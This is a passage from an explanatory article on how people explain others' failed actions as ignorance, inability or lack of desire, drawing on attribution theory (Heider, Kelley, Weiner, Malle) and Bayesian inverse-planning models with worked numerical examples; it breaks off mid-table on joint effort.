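# Ignorance, incompetence or lack of desire: how people explain others' failed actions

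## What it means to fail from ignorance, inability or lack of desire

When a person fails to do something, other people usually explain the failure in one of three ways: the person did not know something, could not do the thing, or did not want to. Suppose a colleague promised a report by Friday and still has not sent it on Monday. She may have thought the deadline was next week, she may have fallen ill or found the analysis too difficult, or she may have decided that the report was not worth giving up her weekend for. An observer who thinks she mistook the date will send a reminder, one who thinks she is struggling may offer help, and one who thinks she did not care will probably give the next job to somebody else.

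Psychologists study how people choose among these explanations, philosophers and lawyers argue over how far each one excuses the failure, and cognitive scientists have tried to express the inference mathematically. A "failed action" is any action, attempt or omission that does not bring about the outcome an observer expected or hoped for. The missing report is an omission, which is harder to interpret than a botched attempt because the observer has no attempt to examine.

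### The three explanations and their parts

Ignorance is the lack of a true belief that the person needs to act well, and it includes holding a false one. The colleague may be ignorant of a fact, such as the date. Or she may know the date but be ignorant of the means, for example if she does not know that the figures she needs are in a shared folder.

Inability means being unable to do something for any reason, including a lack of competence (how well someone can carry out a task when fully trying) or a lack of opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the difference with a tennis player. A trained player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has both the general and the specific ability to serve. When she is miles from any court and has no racquet, she keeps the general ability but loses the specific one. A colleague who writes good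 reports but has no working laptop is in the same position.

Not knowing the means is harder to distinguish from lacking the skill. A retired ski instructor whose body no longer allows skiing may still know how to ski and be able to teach it, so it seems that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. But some philosophers hold that skill is a kind of factual knowledge, in which case every lack of skill would be a sort of ignorance. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, think skills differ from other abilities because people need practice to develop and keep them. This suggests a rough test, by which the colleague who didn't write the report was ignorant of the means if one sentence of instruction would have been enough, and lacked competence if she would have needed months of practice.

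Lack of desire means not wanting the outcome enough to do what it takes to get it, or wanting the opposite. The colleague may be indifferent to the report, or opposed to it because she expects management to use it against her department. Or she may want to send it but want something else more, such as an evening with her children. Observers can easily miss this last case, because she sincerely wants to send the report. COM-B, a model of behaviour change, accounts for it. *Ethical preparedness in health research and care* describes the model as saying that a behaviour requires capability, opportunity, and more motivation for that behaviour than for its rivals. COM-B includes both knowledge and skill in capability. That grouping is reasonable for someone designing a training course, but an observer deciding whether to remind someone or replace them needs to distinguish the two.

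Ordinary people seem to distinguish between ignorance, inability and lack of desire. Fritz Heider, a founder of the psychology of social judgment, divided action into what a person can do and what the person tries to do, and later experiments tested what people require before they call an act intentional. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) describes one that Malle ran with Joshua Knobe in 1997. The experimenters told 132 students about David, who flips a coin to decide whether he and his friends will go to a movie. They varied whether David wants to go, whether he has heard that tails means going, and whether he has the skill to make a coin land as he likes. When David had both the desire and the belief, 81% of the students said that he tried to get tails, compared with 21% when he had the desire alone and 31% when he had the belief alone. Students were also asked whether he got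 tails intentionally, and 76% said yes when he had the skill as well as the belief and desire, but only 3% did when he lacked just the skill.

The coin in that story lands the way David wants, so the experiment bears on failure only indirectly. It shows that students tracked belief, desire and skill separately and gave each a different role. The wider finding that people share a concept of intentional action has held up. *Revisiting the folk concept of intentionality* (Chandrashekar, Chan and colleagues, 2022) replicated the 1997 study of how far people agree about which acts are intentional, though not the coin study.

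### Why the outcome alone cannot settle it

A colleague might fail to send a report on Friday because they have the wrong date, are in hospital or do not care. If each of these makes the failure equally likely, seeing the failure does not change the relative odds of the three explanations. An observer who feels sure of the reason on Monday morning is therefore relying on other evidence or on a prior, which is how probable the observer thought each explanation was before seeing the evidence at hand.

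More evidence about behaviour does not always help explain a failure, because beliefs and desires can trade off against each other. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, a student who crosses campus on a Sunday and finds the library locked. The obvious explanation is that he wanted a book and falsely believed that the library was open. But he may have been nearly certain that it was closed and needed the book so badly that he went anyway, which would be more plausible at midnight on a Saturday and far-fetched at noon on a Tuesday. If he is carrying a book due back tomorrow, he may have known that the library was closed and come only to use the drop box, in which case he has not failed at all.

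More than one explanation can also be true at once. A colleague who is slow with spreadsheets and only mildly interested in the report may fail, though she would have managed with either more skill or more interest. One explanation can also be mistaken for another. In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) point out that people act on the costs and rewards they expect, which may not be the true ones. A colleague who believes that an hour's job will take two weeks may decline it, and she will look unwilling, rather than misinformed, to someone who knows how long it takes.

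### Working backwards from what someone did

According to one account, observers explain failed actions by inverse planning, which means inferring the mental states that would have led a planning agent to act as it did. A planner works from what she wants and believes to what she does, and the observer reasons in the opposite direction. He imagines a colleague who knows the date, can write the report and wants to send it, and asks how likely that person would be to do what this colleague did. He then asks the same about a colleague who has the date wrong, and about the other alternatives. An explanation is more credible the more likely it would have made the observed behaviour and the more plausible it was to begin with.

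In symbols this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence:

P(belief, desire, competence | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire, competence) × P(belief, desire, competence)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to"; the observer divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula leaves out opportunity because it assumes the observer knows the agent's surroundings. An observer who cannot see whether the laptop works has to infer that as well.

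The three-part version combines several models. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) presents a model that infers only an agent's goal and assumes that the agent can see everything relevant, so it cannot attribute a failure to ignorance. Their 2011 model added beliefs. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues added costs that differ from person to person, which can represent competence, since the same report takes an unskilled writer more effort. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) explains that the unknowns belong in one formula because an observer's conclusions about someone's beliefs should affect his conclusions about her desires, and vice versa. The paper does not assume that people consider every combination at once. An observer could settle provisionally on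 a belief, infer the desire, and then revise the belief.

To use the formula, the observer needs a rule for how likely an agent is to take each action open to her. In Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' account, each course of action has a utility, which is the reward of its outcome minus the cost of getting there. Refusing a small favour therefore tells an observer more about an agent's desires than refusing a large one. If the report would have taken ten minutes and the colleague knowingly left it undone, she must have valued it at less than ten minutes of her time. If it would have taken thirty hours, the observer learns only that she valued it at less than thirty hours, and she may still have valued it a good deal.

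People do not always take the best option, however, and the models allow for this with the softmax rule:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility of the action)

The noise parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the option with the higher utility. Suppose that sending the report is worth one unit more to the colleague than not sending it. With β at 0 she chooses at random and sends it half the time. With β at 1 she sends it 73% of the time, and with β at 5 more than 99%. (Some authors divide by a noise parameter instead of multiplying, so that a larger number means more noise.)

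How an observer explains a failed action depends heavily on β. An observer who assumes a high value leaves almost no room for slips, so he must conclude from a missing report that the colleague did not know, could not or did not want to. If he assumes a low value, he can explain it as a slip. Baker and colleagues show the same thing with a woman who stops in the street, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically towards one goal, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. A model that allows her only a single fixed goal can explain the turn only as noise, while models with richer goals can make sense of it. In the 2017 study, Baker and colleagues chose the value of β that best matched their participants' judgments, so it describes how orderly observers seem to expect other people to be, not how orderly people are. Jara-Ettinger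 and colleagues suspect that everyday observers expect too much order, and read a failure to help as unwillingness when the person wanted to help but planned badly.

### The late report, with numbers

Suppose that on Monday, before hearing from the colleague, an observer gives a probability of 0.2 to her not knowing when the report was due, 0.3 to her being unable to write it and 0.5 to her not wanting to. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of these is true. Then she writes to ask when the report is due. Somebody who does not know the date would be quite likely to ask, say with probability 0.5. Somebody who was unable or unwilling to write the report might still ask, to find out how much time is left or to look busy, but this is much less likely, say with probability 0.1 in each case.

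| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the question | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 56% |
| Could not | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 17% |
| Did not want to | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 28% |

The products add up to 0.18, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors, the probabilities after the evidence (they sum to 101 because of rounding). Ignorance has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but it is not certain, and an observer with different priors would have reached different posteriors. The odds between inability and unwillingness are still three to five, because the question was equally probable under both. To separate those two, the observer needs another kind of evidence, such as whether she was at her desk until midnight on Thursday.

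### When one cause explains away another

The explanations in the table compete because the example allows only one of them to be true. Real causes can coincide, but they still compete through explaining away, in which learning of one cause of an outcome makes another cause less probable. *Explaining 'explaining away'* (Wellman and Henrion, 1993) describes this as the confirmation of one cause reducing the need to invoke others.

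Suppose the colleague is unwilling with probability 0.2 and her laptop is broken with probability 0.1, that the two are independent, and that either is enough to stop the report while nothing else can. The report then fails to arrive 28% of the time, and when it does, the probability that she was unwilling rises from 20% to 71%. If the observer then learns that the laptop was broken, that fully accounts for the missing report, and the probability of unwillingness drops back to 20%. It does not drop to zero, since she may also have had no intention of writing the report. If the laptop had turned out to be fine, the probability of unwillingness would have risen to 100%. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) call this converse effect augmentation in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*.

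People make the downward correction only weakly. Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018), in *Explaining away*, gave participants a puzzle with the same structure and numbers, in which a light bulb comes on if at least one of two biased coins lands heads. Learning that the coin less likely to land heads had done so should have lowered the probability of heads on the other by 51 percentage points, but participants lowered it by 14 on average. Fewer than half of that group had correctly reported the starting probabilities, which makes the comparison less clear. In another group, with fair coins, everyone reported them correctly, yet the average estimate barely moved when it should have fallen by 17 points. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), which compared people with language models, also found only a weak effect in people, but a strong one in most of the models. If people also correct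 too little outside puzzles, they will remain more suspicious of a colleague with a good excuse than they should be.

Sometimes, though, a weak correction is right. The full effect depends on the causes being independent, and Cruz and colleagues note that a strong enough positive correlation between them can reverse it. For example, someone who dislikes writing reports may never have learned the software, so evidence that she cannot use it may also be evidence that she did not want to write the report.

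Even when two causes of a failure are independent, learning that one was present need not make the other less likely. The condition Liefgreen and colleagues give for explaining away amounts to requiring that the probability of failure with neither cause present, multiplied by the probability with both, be smaller than the product of the probabilities with each cause alone. For example, the colleague who may be slow with spreadsheets and may be lukewarm about the report might usually finish it if only one of these is true, by working late if she is slow but keen or by rushing if she is quick but lukewarm. If she fails 10% of the time in either of those cases, 10% of the time when she is quick and keen, and always when she is slow and lukewarm, the condition is not met, because 0.1 × 1 is larger than 0.1 × 0.1. If slowness and lukewarmness each start at 50%, the missing report raises the probability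 that she was lukewarm to 85%, and learning that she is slow raises it to 91%.

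## Explaining success and failure in attribution theory

Psychologists had worked out much of this reasoning in words before anyone wrote it as probabilities. Their field, attribution theory, studies how ordinary people explain behaviour and its results. It began with Fritz Heider's *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* (1958), which aimed to set out the concepts people use when they say that somebody can do something, wants to do it or tried to. *The Discovery of Common-Sense Psychology* quotes his argument that psychologists must study this "naive psychology", whether or not its principles are valid, because it guides how people react to one another.

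### Can and try

In Heider's analysis, the result of an action depends on the person and the environment. The person contributes ability, which means much the same as competence, and trying. A person "can" do something when her ability is greater than the difficulty of the task. That difficulty may be lasting or temporary. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) gives the example of someone who rows across a lake, who may succeed because the lake is narrow, a lasting cause, or because the wind is helpful, a temporary one. Trying consists of an intention, which is what the person is trying to do, and exertion, which is how hard she tries.

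*An attributional analysis of achievement motivation* (Weiner and Kukla, 1970) explains Heider's view that reaching a goal takes both "can" and "try". Heider suggested that the two multiply, so that a gifted person who makes no effort achieves as little as a hard worker with no ability. An observer who knows the outcome and one of the two can therefore infer the other. If Elena fails a statistics exam that an average student could pass, an observer who knows that she worked hard can infer that she has little ability in statistics, and one who knows that she is good at statistics can infer that she did not work much.

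*Programming Common Sense* presents a computer model of Heider's analysis and argues that several published results on attribution follow from the analysis by logic alone, so experimenters had no need to test them. This objection is partly fair. Heider's definitions imply that a person who tried and failed at something easy could not do it, and no experiment is needed to establish that. But an experiment can show whether people actually draw the inference, and in the puzzle with the light bulb and the two coins, they drew an equally logical one much too weakly.

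### From an act to an intention

In *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965), Edward Jones and Keith Davis studied how observers infer an actor's intentions from an act. On their account, an observer can conclude that the actor intended an effect only if the actor knew the act would have that effect and was able to bring it about. The observer can infer a lasting trait only after inferring the intention.

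Suppose that Elena hands in a blank paper after ten minutes, and her flatmate suspects that she wants to fail so that she can leave a course her parents chose. The flatmate has to assume that Elena knew the paper counted and did not mistake it for a practice test. Anyone can hand in a blank paper, so the ability condition has to be adjusted to concern whether Elena could have passed. If she could not answer a single question, the blank paper is poor evidence of what she wanted. An observer who follows Jones and Davis therefore has to rule out ignorance and inability before concluding anything about desire.

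Even then the desire may be unclear. In Jones and Davis's theory, the observer compares the effects of what the person did with the effects of what she could have done instead. If handing in a blank paper got Elena out of the course and also got her to a friend's wedding on time, the observer cannot tell which she wanted. The observer also learns little about Elena in particular from an effect that nearly everybody would welcome. In *The Correspondence Bias* (1995), Gilbert and Malone trace to Jones and Davis a general rule that observers should not use a person's character to explain what the situation already explains. They compare this to a balloon rising on a windy day, which does not prove that the balloon contains helium.

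### Kelley's test

Kelley (1973), in *The processes of causal attribution*, summarised a test he had proposed six years earlier. According to Alicke et al. (2015), researchers of the period pictured ordinary people as "intuitive scientists", and Kelley's observer fits that description well. The observer looks for the factor that is present when the effect is present and absent when the effect is absent. This requires three pieces of information, which Kelley called consensus (whether other people fail the exam), distinctiveness (whether Elena fails only this exam) and consistency (whether she fails it each time she takes it).

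| Do other students fail it? | Does Elena fail other exams? | Does she fail it again at the resit? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few do | Yes | Yes | Something about Elena |
| Most do | No | Yes | Something about the exam |
| Few do | No | No | Something about that day |

McArthur (1972) gave people short descriptions of behaviour along with these kinds of information. Their explanations mostly changed as Kelley predicted, though consensus had the least influence.

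Attributing the failure to "something about Elena" leaves the specific cause open. She may be weak at mathematics, she may not have revised, or she may have the wrong idea of what the exam covers, and each of these could produce the top row of the table. *Relating Covariation Information to Causal Dimensions through Principles of Contrast and Invariance* makes the related criticism that researchers treated a few standard answers as the whole range of explanations people give. Kelley's logic can help distinguish Elena's possible reasons for failing if the observer varies more conditions. If she passes once a scholarship depends on the result, that suggests she had not been trying. If she passes once somebody gives her the right syllabus, she had not known what the exam covered. If she fails in both cases, lack of ability becomes more likely. But an observer who has seen one failed exam can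 seldom make these comparisons.

For single cases Kelley offered the discounting principle, which is explaining away without the numbers: if Elena had a fever on the day, her failure is weaker evidence that she is bad at statistics. Kelley also described a converse, in which a cause deserves more weight when the outcome happened despite something that should have prevented it. If Elena fails after a term of private lessons, the observer has more reason to think that she lacked ability or did no work. (Kelley called this augmentation, in a slightly different sense from Cruz and colleagues.)

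### When ability can replace effort

How much an observer should discount depends on how the causes combine. Anna Kun and Bernard Weiner studied this in 1973, using Kelley's distinction between causes that are each sufficient for an outcome and causes that are all necessary for it. A hard exam may take both ability and effort, while either may be enough for an easy one. (The word "sufficient" is a little loose here, since even a brilliant student has to turn up and write something.)

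Suppose there is a 50% chance that Elena has the ability and, independently, a 50% chance that she tried.

| Result | Probability that she tried | If she turns out to be able | If she turns out not to be able |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes a hard exam | 100% | 100% | Impossible |
| Fails a hard exam | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Passes an easy exam | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| Fails an easy exam | 0% | Impossible | 0% |

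Discounting happens in the two middle rows. When Elena fails a hard exam, learning that she lacks ability makes it more likely that she tried, because her lack of ability is enough to explain the result. When she fails an easy exam, neither cause can be discounted, because she must have lacked both ability and effort. Kun and Weiner found that people tend to reason this way, looking for two causes behind an unusual result, such as passing a hard exam or failing an easy one, and settling for one when the result is ordinary.

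### Four causes and three dimensions

Weiner developed the best-known theory of how people explain success and failure. In 1971, he and his colleagues named ability, effort, task difficulty and luck as the main causes people see. They classed them by locus (whether the cause lies inside or outside the person) and stability (whether it lasts). Weiner later added controllability (whether anyone can change the cause at will).

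| Cause | Locus | Stability | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Internal | Stable | Uncontrollable |
| Effort | Internal | Unstable | Controllable |
| Task difficulty | External | Stable | Uncontrollable |
| Luck | External | Unstable | Uncontrollable |

The third dimension, controllability, addresses a gap that Rosenbaum noticed in 1972. Effort, mood and tiredness are all internal and unstable, so the first two dimensions don't distinguish them, even though people can usually control how hard they try but not how tired they are.

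By 1985 Weiner had found several faults in the original table. People may see ability as unstable if they think it can improve with learning, and they often see effort as a stable trait, which they call laziness or industriousness. A teacher can make a task easier, and some people think of luck as something a person has. Weiner suggested that "aptitude", "temporary exertion", "objective task characteristics" and "chance" would have been clearer labels. He concluded that the dimensions stay the same but people differ over where a given cause belongs on them. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher cannot predict a participant's reaction to "lack of effort" without asking how the participant understands it.

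The evidence for the dimensions is fairly good. Weiner reviewed ten studies of how people explain success and failure, most of them in school or university settings, and ability and effort were the most common explanations. He also reviewed seven statistical studies of how people group causes. Nearly all found a locus dimension, and most found stability and something like control. However, ratings on the three dimensions are correlated. In 1983, Anderson had people rate 63 common causes and found high correlations, which might mean that there are fewer than three dimensions. Weiner replied that height and weight are also correlated, but nobody concludes that they are the same thing.

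A cause's stability affects what people expect next. An observer who thinks Elena lacks aptitude will expect her to fail again, while one who thinks she was ill will not. Weiner cites research on parole in which decision-makers saw more risk in an offender whose crime they attributed to a lasting personality trait than in one who had been temporarily out of work. In another set of studies, people asked strangers to give blood. Those who blamed a refusal on a poor approach or too little effort expected to do better next time and kept trying longer than those who thought they were no good at persuading people.

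### From control to anger, sympathy and help

Controllability affects how people feel about the person who failed. In experiments reported in Weiner and Kukla (1970), participants rewarded or punished students described by their ability, effort and result. Weiner (1980) later commented that students with low ability who tried hard and succeeded received the most reward, while students with high ability who did not try and failed received the most punishment. High ability therefore increased the punishment for failing without trying. Weiner credited the idea to an earlier study by Schmitt, which compared punishments for wrongdoers who were unable to do otherwise, for example because they lacked money, with punishments for those who were unwilling.

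Weiner argues that emotions link how people explain a failure to how they respond to it. Observers feel anger if they think the person could control the cause of the failure, and pity (which later researchers usually call "sympathy") if they think the person could not. Anger then leads them to refuse help or to punish, while sympathy leads them to help. In one of Weiner's experiments from 1980, a student who has missed a class asks to borrow someone's notes. Participants felt more sympathy and were more willing to lend the notes if he had trouble with his eyes than if he had gone to the beach. People also use this link when they make excuses. Someone who misses a dinner tends to mention a flat tyre but keep quiet about having stayed in to watch television, and Weiner reports that five-year-olds already understand such tactics.

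Rudolph, Roesch and colleagues (2004), including Weiner, tested the whole chain in *A meta‐analytic review of help giving and aggression from an attributional perspective*, which covered 64 investigations with more than 12,000 participants. The combined data supported the chain, with judgments of responsibility predicting anger and sympathy, and these emotions predicting help and aggression. The support is weaker for the order of events than for the links between them. A study that asks participants about control, feelings and help in one sitting cannot easily show that the feelings came before the decision to help, because somebody who has already decided not to lend his notes may become annoyed to justify the decision.

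People also behave roughly as the theory predicts when they have to give real help. *Attributional style moderates the impact of causal controllability information on helping behavior* reports that people observed in a natural setting helped a person in need more when the need was not due to negligence. How much this mattered depended on whether the helper was generally inclined to see misfortunes as controllable. Weiner warns that the links between causes and emotions are common but not universal.

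### Where ignorance fits

Suppose that Elena is good at statistics, revised for six weeks and failed an easy exam because she had last year's syllabus. According to the table of results above, this outcome is impossible. Her failure is also hard to place among Weiner's four causes, since her ability and effort were high and the task was easy. An observer could call it bad luck, but that would be odd if she had ignored three emails about the syllabus change.

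People do mention knowledge when they explain results. In Anderson's study, one of the ten that Weiner reviewed, general knowledge was among the four most common explanations. Weiner came closest to addressing the problem when he compared failing through lack of effort with failing through poor strategy. A student may knowingly make no effort but would not knowingly use a bad strategy. Weiner considered adding intentionality as a fourth dimension to capture this difference but did not, partly because it makes little sense to call a cause such as aptitude "unintentional".

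The three existing dimensions can still classify Elena's mistake. It is internal, it need not last, and it was controllable if she could easily have checked the syllabus, so it belongs with lack of effort. If the department had sent her the wrong document, it would belong with tiredness. This classification works quite well as a guide to anger. In a large survey by the psychologist James Averill, 59% of the episodes that made people angry involved an act they thought voluntary and unjustified, and another 28% involved an accident the other person could have avoided, for example with more care or foresight. So people get angry at mistakes if they think the person should have known better.

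The scheme leaves out how each cause of failure could be remedied. Tiredness passes with rest, and a student who is not trying needs a reason to try. A false belief may last for years if nobody corrects it but may disappear in a minute if somebody does, so an observer learns little from classifying it as stable or unstable.

Weiner's "effort" describes how hard someone tried but not why, so the scheme also leaves out what the person wanted. Suppose one student did no revision because she thought the exam was next month, and another did none because she did not care. Both failed through lack of effort, and an observer who considers only effort will treat them alike. Low effort can also come from having a sick child at home or believing that revision never helps.

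### Reasons and causes

Bertram Malle (2003), in *Attributions as Behavior Explanations*, criticises the version of attribution theory that dominates textbooks, which is mostly Kelley's, and offers a different theory. He argues that people explain unintentional events, such as tripping or feeling sad, by their causes, and intentional acts mainly by the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires she acted on. Knobe and Malle give the example of a man who ran away because he thought there was a bear in the room. This explanation does not mention a trait, and it cannot be about the situation either, because there may have been no bear.

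Malle also allows other kinds of explanation for intentional acts. An observer may mention the background to someone's reasons, such as growing up in a family that thought little of exams, or the factors that enabled an action to succeed, such as skill. He mainly objects that a choice between "person" and "situation" fails to distinguish these kinds of explanation. His theory relies on the shared concept of intentional action that Chandrashekar and colleagues confirmed.

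Malle and Ickes (2000) argue in *Fritz Heider* that attribution researchers lost this distinction by misreading Heider. He had separated "personal causality", meaning intentional action, from "impersonal causality", which covered everything unintentional, including what people do unintentionally. Later researchers took this for a contrast between the person and the situation, and dropped intentions from their models. Heider was partly responsible, since he analysed reasons as beliefs and desires in only a few pages and seldom returned to them.

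Malle's account distinguishes ignorance from desire as explanations for an omission, while Weiner's table has one entry for both. "She did not revise because she thought the exam was next month" explains the omission by a belief that happens to be false, whereas "She did not revise because she wanted to go skiing" explains it by a desire.

Defenders of attribution theory can fairly reply that students do not usually intend to fail exams, so by Malle's own rule people should explain a failed exam by causes, which Weiner's theory describes. According to Malle and Ickes, Heider said in a 1976 interview that asking why somebody succeeded or failed is different from asking why she did what she did. He thought that Weiner had handled the first question well but that researchers had neglected motives. On this view, the two theories explain different steps. Elena failed because she had not revised,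 which is a cause, and she had not revised because of her beliefs and desires, which are her reasons.

Another reply is that reasons are themselves causes. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued this in 1963. After Buss accused attribution researchers of confusing reasons with causes, *Reasons and Other Causes* (Locke and Pennington, 1982) made the same argument within the field. But Malle's claim is about how people explain things, and people may still treat reasons as a special kind of cause even if all reasons are causes. Defenders can also point to the dimensions' influence on theories of emotion. Appraisal theories derive feelings from how people judge events, and *The Attributional Approach to Emotion and Motivation* (Reisenzein, 2014) credits Weiner's influence for the inclusion of at least one dimension for causal attribution in every later theory of this kind.

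Reasons also matter in Weiner's chain, though. If Elena missed the exam to take her brother to hospital, her absence was entirely under her control, but hardly anybody would be angry with her. Averill's respondents were angry about acts that were voluntary and unjustified, and an observer cannot judge whether an act was justified without knowing the reason for it. Weiner's later work, *Judgments of Responsibility* (1995), treats a good reason as a mitigating circumstance, so a person can have control over a failure without being responsible for it.

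## Inferring ability and effort together

In Heider's analysis, an observer who knows how a task turned out can work out a person's ability from her effort, or her effort from her ability. Often he knows neither, but he may know what she stood to gain, and people tend to try harder when more is at stake. If she fails when the prize is large, she was probably trying, so the failure is stronger evidence that she lacks the ability. Cognitive scientists have built this reasoning into models that infer ability and effort together, and have compared the models with the judgments of children and adults.

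### Reward minus cost

The models start from the naive utility calculus, the theory that people expect others to choose whatever has the highest utility, or reward minus cost. Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2014), in *I'd do anything for a cookie (but I won't do that)*, write it as:

U(a, s) = R(s) − C(a)

Here a is the action and s is the situation it leads to. If Sally climbs over a wall to get a cookie, an observer can conclude that the cookie was worth the effort to her, but not how much she wanted it or how hard the climb was for her. She may love cookies, or she may climb so easily that she would do it even for a mediocre one.

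The theory lets the cost of an action depend on a person's competence, and it lets rewards vary because some people value a cookie more than others do. In this theory, a person is unable to do something when its cost to them exceeds any available reward. This is convenient because one formula covers both ability and desire. But it treats someone who cannot climb the wall much like someone who hates climbing, and an observer deciding whether to offer climbing lessons needs to distinguish the two.

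### What children infer when nobody tries

Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested the theory on five- and six-year-olds. They chose this age because the tasks require children to remember which puppet likes what. They do not claim that the ability first appears at this age. Even infants seem to expect agents to take efficient routes to their goals.

In the first experiment, a puppet called Ernie chose between a banana and a slice of watermelon. When both were on a low box, he took the banana. When the banana was on a tall box that tired him out, he took the watermelon. (For some children the fruits were the other way round.) Ernie had taken each fruit once, so children couldn't tell which he preferred just by counting his choices. Of 16 children, 12 correctly picked the fruit he had chosen when both were easy to reach. In a control condition, where both fruits stayed on the table and took the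 same effort to get, 7 of 16 did so, which is about what would be expected from guessing.

The second experiment comes closer to explaining failures, because two puppets behaved identically and children had to judge which one lacked an ability. The experimenters explained that Cookie Monster liked cookies better than crackers, that Grover liked both equally, and that only one of them could climb the tall box. When both treats were on the low box, each puppet took the cookie. When the cookie was on the tall box, each took the cracker and did not try to climb. Asked which puppet could not climb, 12 of 16 children chose Cookie Monster. Grover had no reason to climb because he liked the cracker just as much, whereas Cookie Monster had given up the treat he preferred. In another version, with clovers and daisies instead of treats, Grover had the strong preference, and 13 of 16 children said that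 he was the one who could not climb.

The groups were small, and 16 children who were all guessing would get 12 or more right about 4% of the time. But across the groups, 25 of 32 children answered correctly, which would happen by guessing only about once in a thousand tries. The children also had more information than most observers, because they knew what each puppet liked and that exactly one of them was unable to climb. Someone who sees a colleague turn down a difficult assignment usually doesn't know how much she wanted it or whether anything was stopping her.

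An observer can sometimes set up a choice to make it more informative. In the third experiment, children had to find out whether a puppet could climb by placing one treat on a tall box and another on a low box. Fourteen of 16 put the puppet's favourite on the tall box. If they had put the other treat there, the puppet would have stayed on the low box whether or not he could climb, so they would have learned nothing. Similarly, checking whether a student passes is more informative about ability when a scholarship depends on the result.

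### Strength, effort and a heavy box

The puppets either climbed or did not, but in most tasks people can vary how hard they try. *Collaborative decision making is grounded in representations of other people's competence* (Xiang, Vélez and Gershman, 2023) extends the earlier models to cover this, in what it calls the belief–desire–competence framework. In its main example, contestants try to lift a heavy box for money. Competence is a contestant's strength, and effort is the share of that strength she uses. She lifts the box if her strength multiplied by her effort is at least as great as its weight. This follows Heider in multiplying "can" by "try", but adds that the contestant chooses her effort by considering what the lift would earn her.

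An observer sees whether the box goes up and knows the reward, and infers the rest by inverse planning. For one person lifting alone, the inference looks like this:

P(strength, effort | outcome, reward) ∝ P(outcome | strength, effort) × P(effort | strength, reward) × P(strength)

The first term on the right is the chance that a given strength and effort would produce the outcome. The second describes how hard someone of that strength would try for that reward, and the third is the observer's prior about how strong people are. Beliefs matter once two people lift together, because the effort worth making depends on the partner's effort. Each contestant therefore has to consider her partner's strength and how much effort the partner expects from her.

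Fifty participants in the first experiment watched six contests, each with a new pair of contestants trying to lift a box. Each contestant tried alone for $10 in the first round and alone for $20 in the second, and in the third they tried together for $20 each. A contestant of average strength (5 on a scale from 1 to 10) could just lift the box with full effort. After every round, participants rated each contestant's strength and the effort of anyone who had lifted the box. They also predicted the chance of success before the second and third rounds. The four solo attempts in each contest ranged from all failures to all lifts, and in some contests a contestant failed for $10 and then succeeded for $20.

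### The inference with small numbers

Suppose a contestant's strength is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8, she uses either half her strength or all of it, and she lifts the box if her strength times her effort is at least 5. Only contestants with strength 6 or 8 can lift the box, and only with full effort, so the chance that she is strong enough is 1/2 before the first round. Suppose also that she makes a full effort half the time for $10.

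She fails. A weak contestant would certainly have failed, and a strong one would have failed half the time, so the chance that she is strong enough falls to 1/3:

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3

Now the reward doubles, and the chance of full effort rises to 90%. A strong contestant would fail only one time in ten, so if she fails again, the chance that she is strong enough falls to 1/21, or about 5%:

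(1/3 × 1/10) / (1/3 × 1/10 + 2/3 × 1) = 1/21

If the reward had stayed at $10, with full effort still only 50% likely, the second failure would have left a chance of 1/5.

| What the observer has seen | Strong enough | Full effort for $10 | Full effort for $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Failed for $10 | 33% | 33% | 90% |
| Failed for $10, failed for $20 | 5% | 48% | 86% |
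| Failed for $10, lifted for $20 | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The second failure also changes how the observer explains the first. After one failure, he thinks it fairly unlikely that she made a full effort. After two, the probability that she made a full effort the first time rises almost to its initial value, because her weakness now explains that failure and he has less reason to suppose that she held back. If she instead lifts the box for $20, her success is the clearest evidence of low motivation in the example, because he then knows that she could have lifted it for $10 and did not try hard enough.

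The calculation assumes that weak and strong contestants are equally likely to make a full effort. But a contestant who knows that she cannot lift the box has little reason to try hard, whatever the prize, so an observer who sees her barely trying should not conclude that she could have lifted it. The calculation also assumes that she knows and cares about the higher reward. If nobody told her that the prize had doubled, her second failure is no more informative than another failure for $10. Similarly, if a colleague doesn't know that her promotion depends on a report, missing its deadline is no more informative than missing any other. Because a failure without full effort is weak evidence about ability, people may deliberately hold back to protect their reputation. *A signaling theory of self-handicapping* (Xiang, Gershman and Gerstenberg, 2026) models this behavior.

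### When two people who failed try together

Two contestants who have each failed twice may still succeed together. In the small example, each has a 10/21 probability of having strength 2 and the same probability of having strength 4. If both make a full effort and their forces add up, they fail only if both have strength 2, so they have about a 77% chance of lifting the box.

Whether they make that effort depends on what each expects of the other. Zimmerman (2025), in *Thinking About Collaborators*, describes two simpler rules that Xiang and colleagues compared with their own. Under the solitary rule, each contestant assumes that the partner will do nothing, and tries as hard as she would alone. Under the compensatory rule, each assumes that the partner will make a full effort, and adds only what is missing. The joint effort model has each contestant work out what the other will contribute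 and adjust her own effort to match. The rules lead to different results for weak and strong pairs:

| Pair | Solitary effort | Compensatory effort | Joint effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have strength 4 | Neither can lift it alone, so neither tries | Each expects 4 from the other and adds 1, which is too little | They share the work and lift it |
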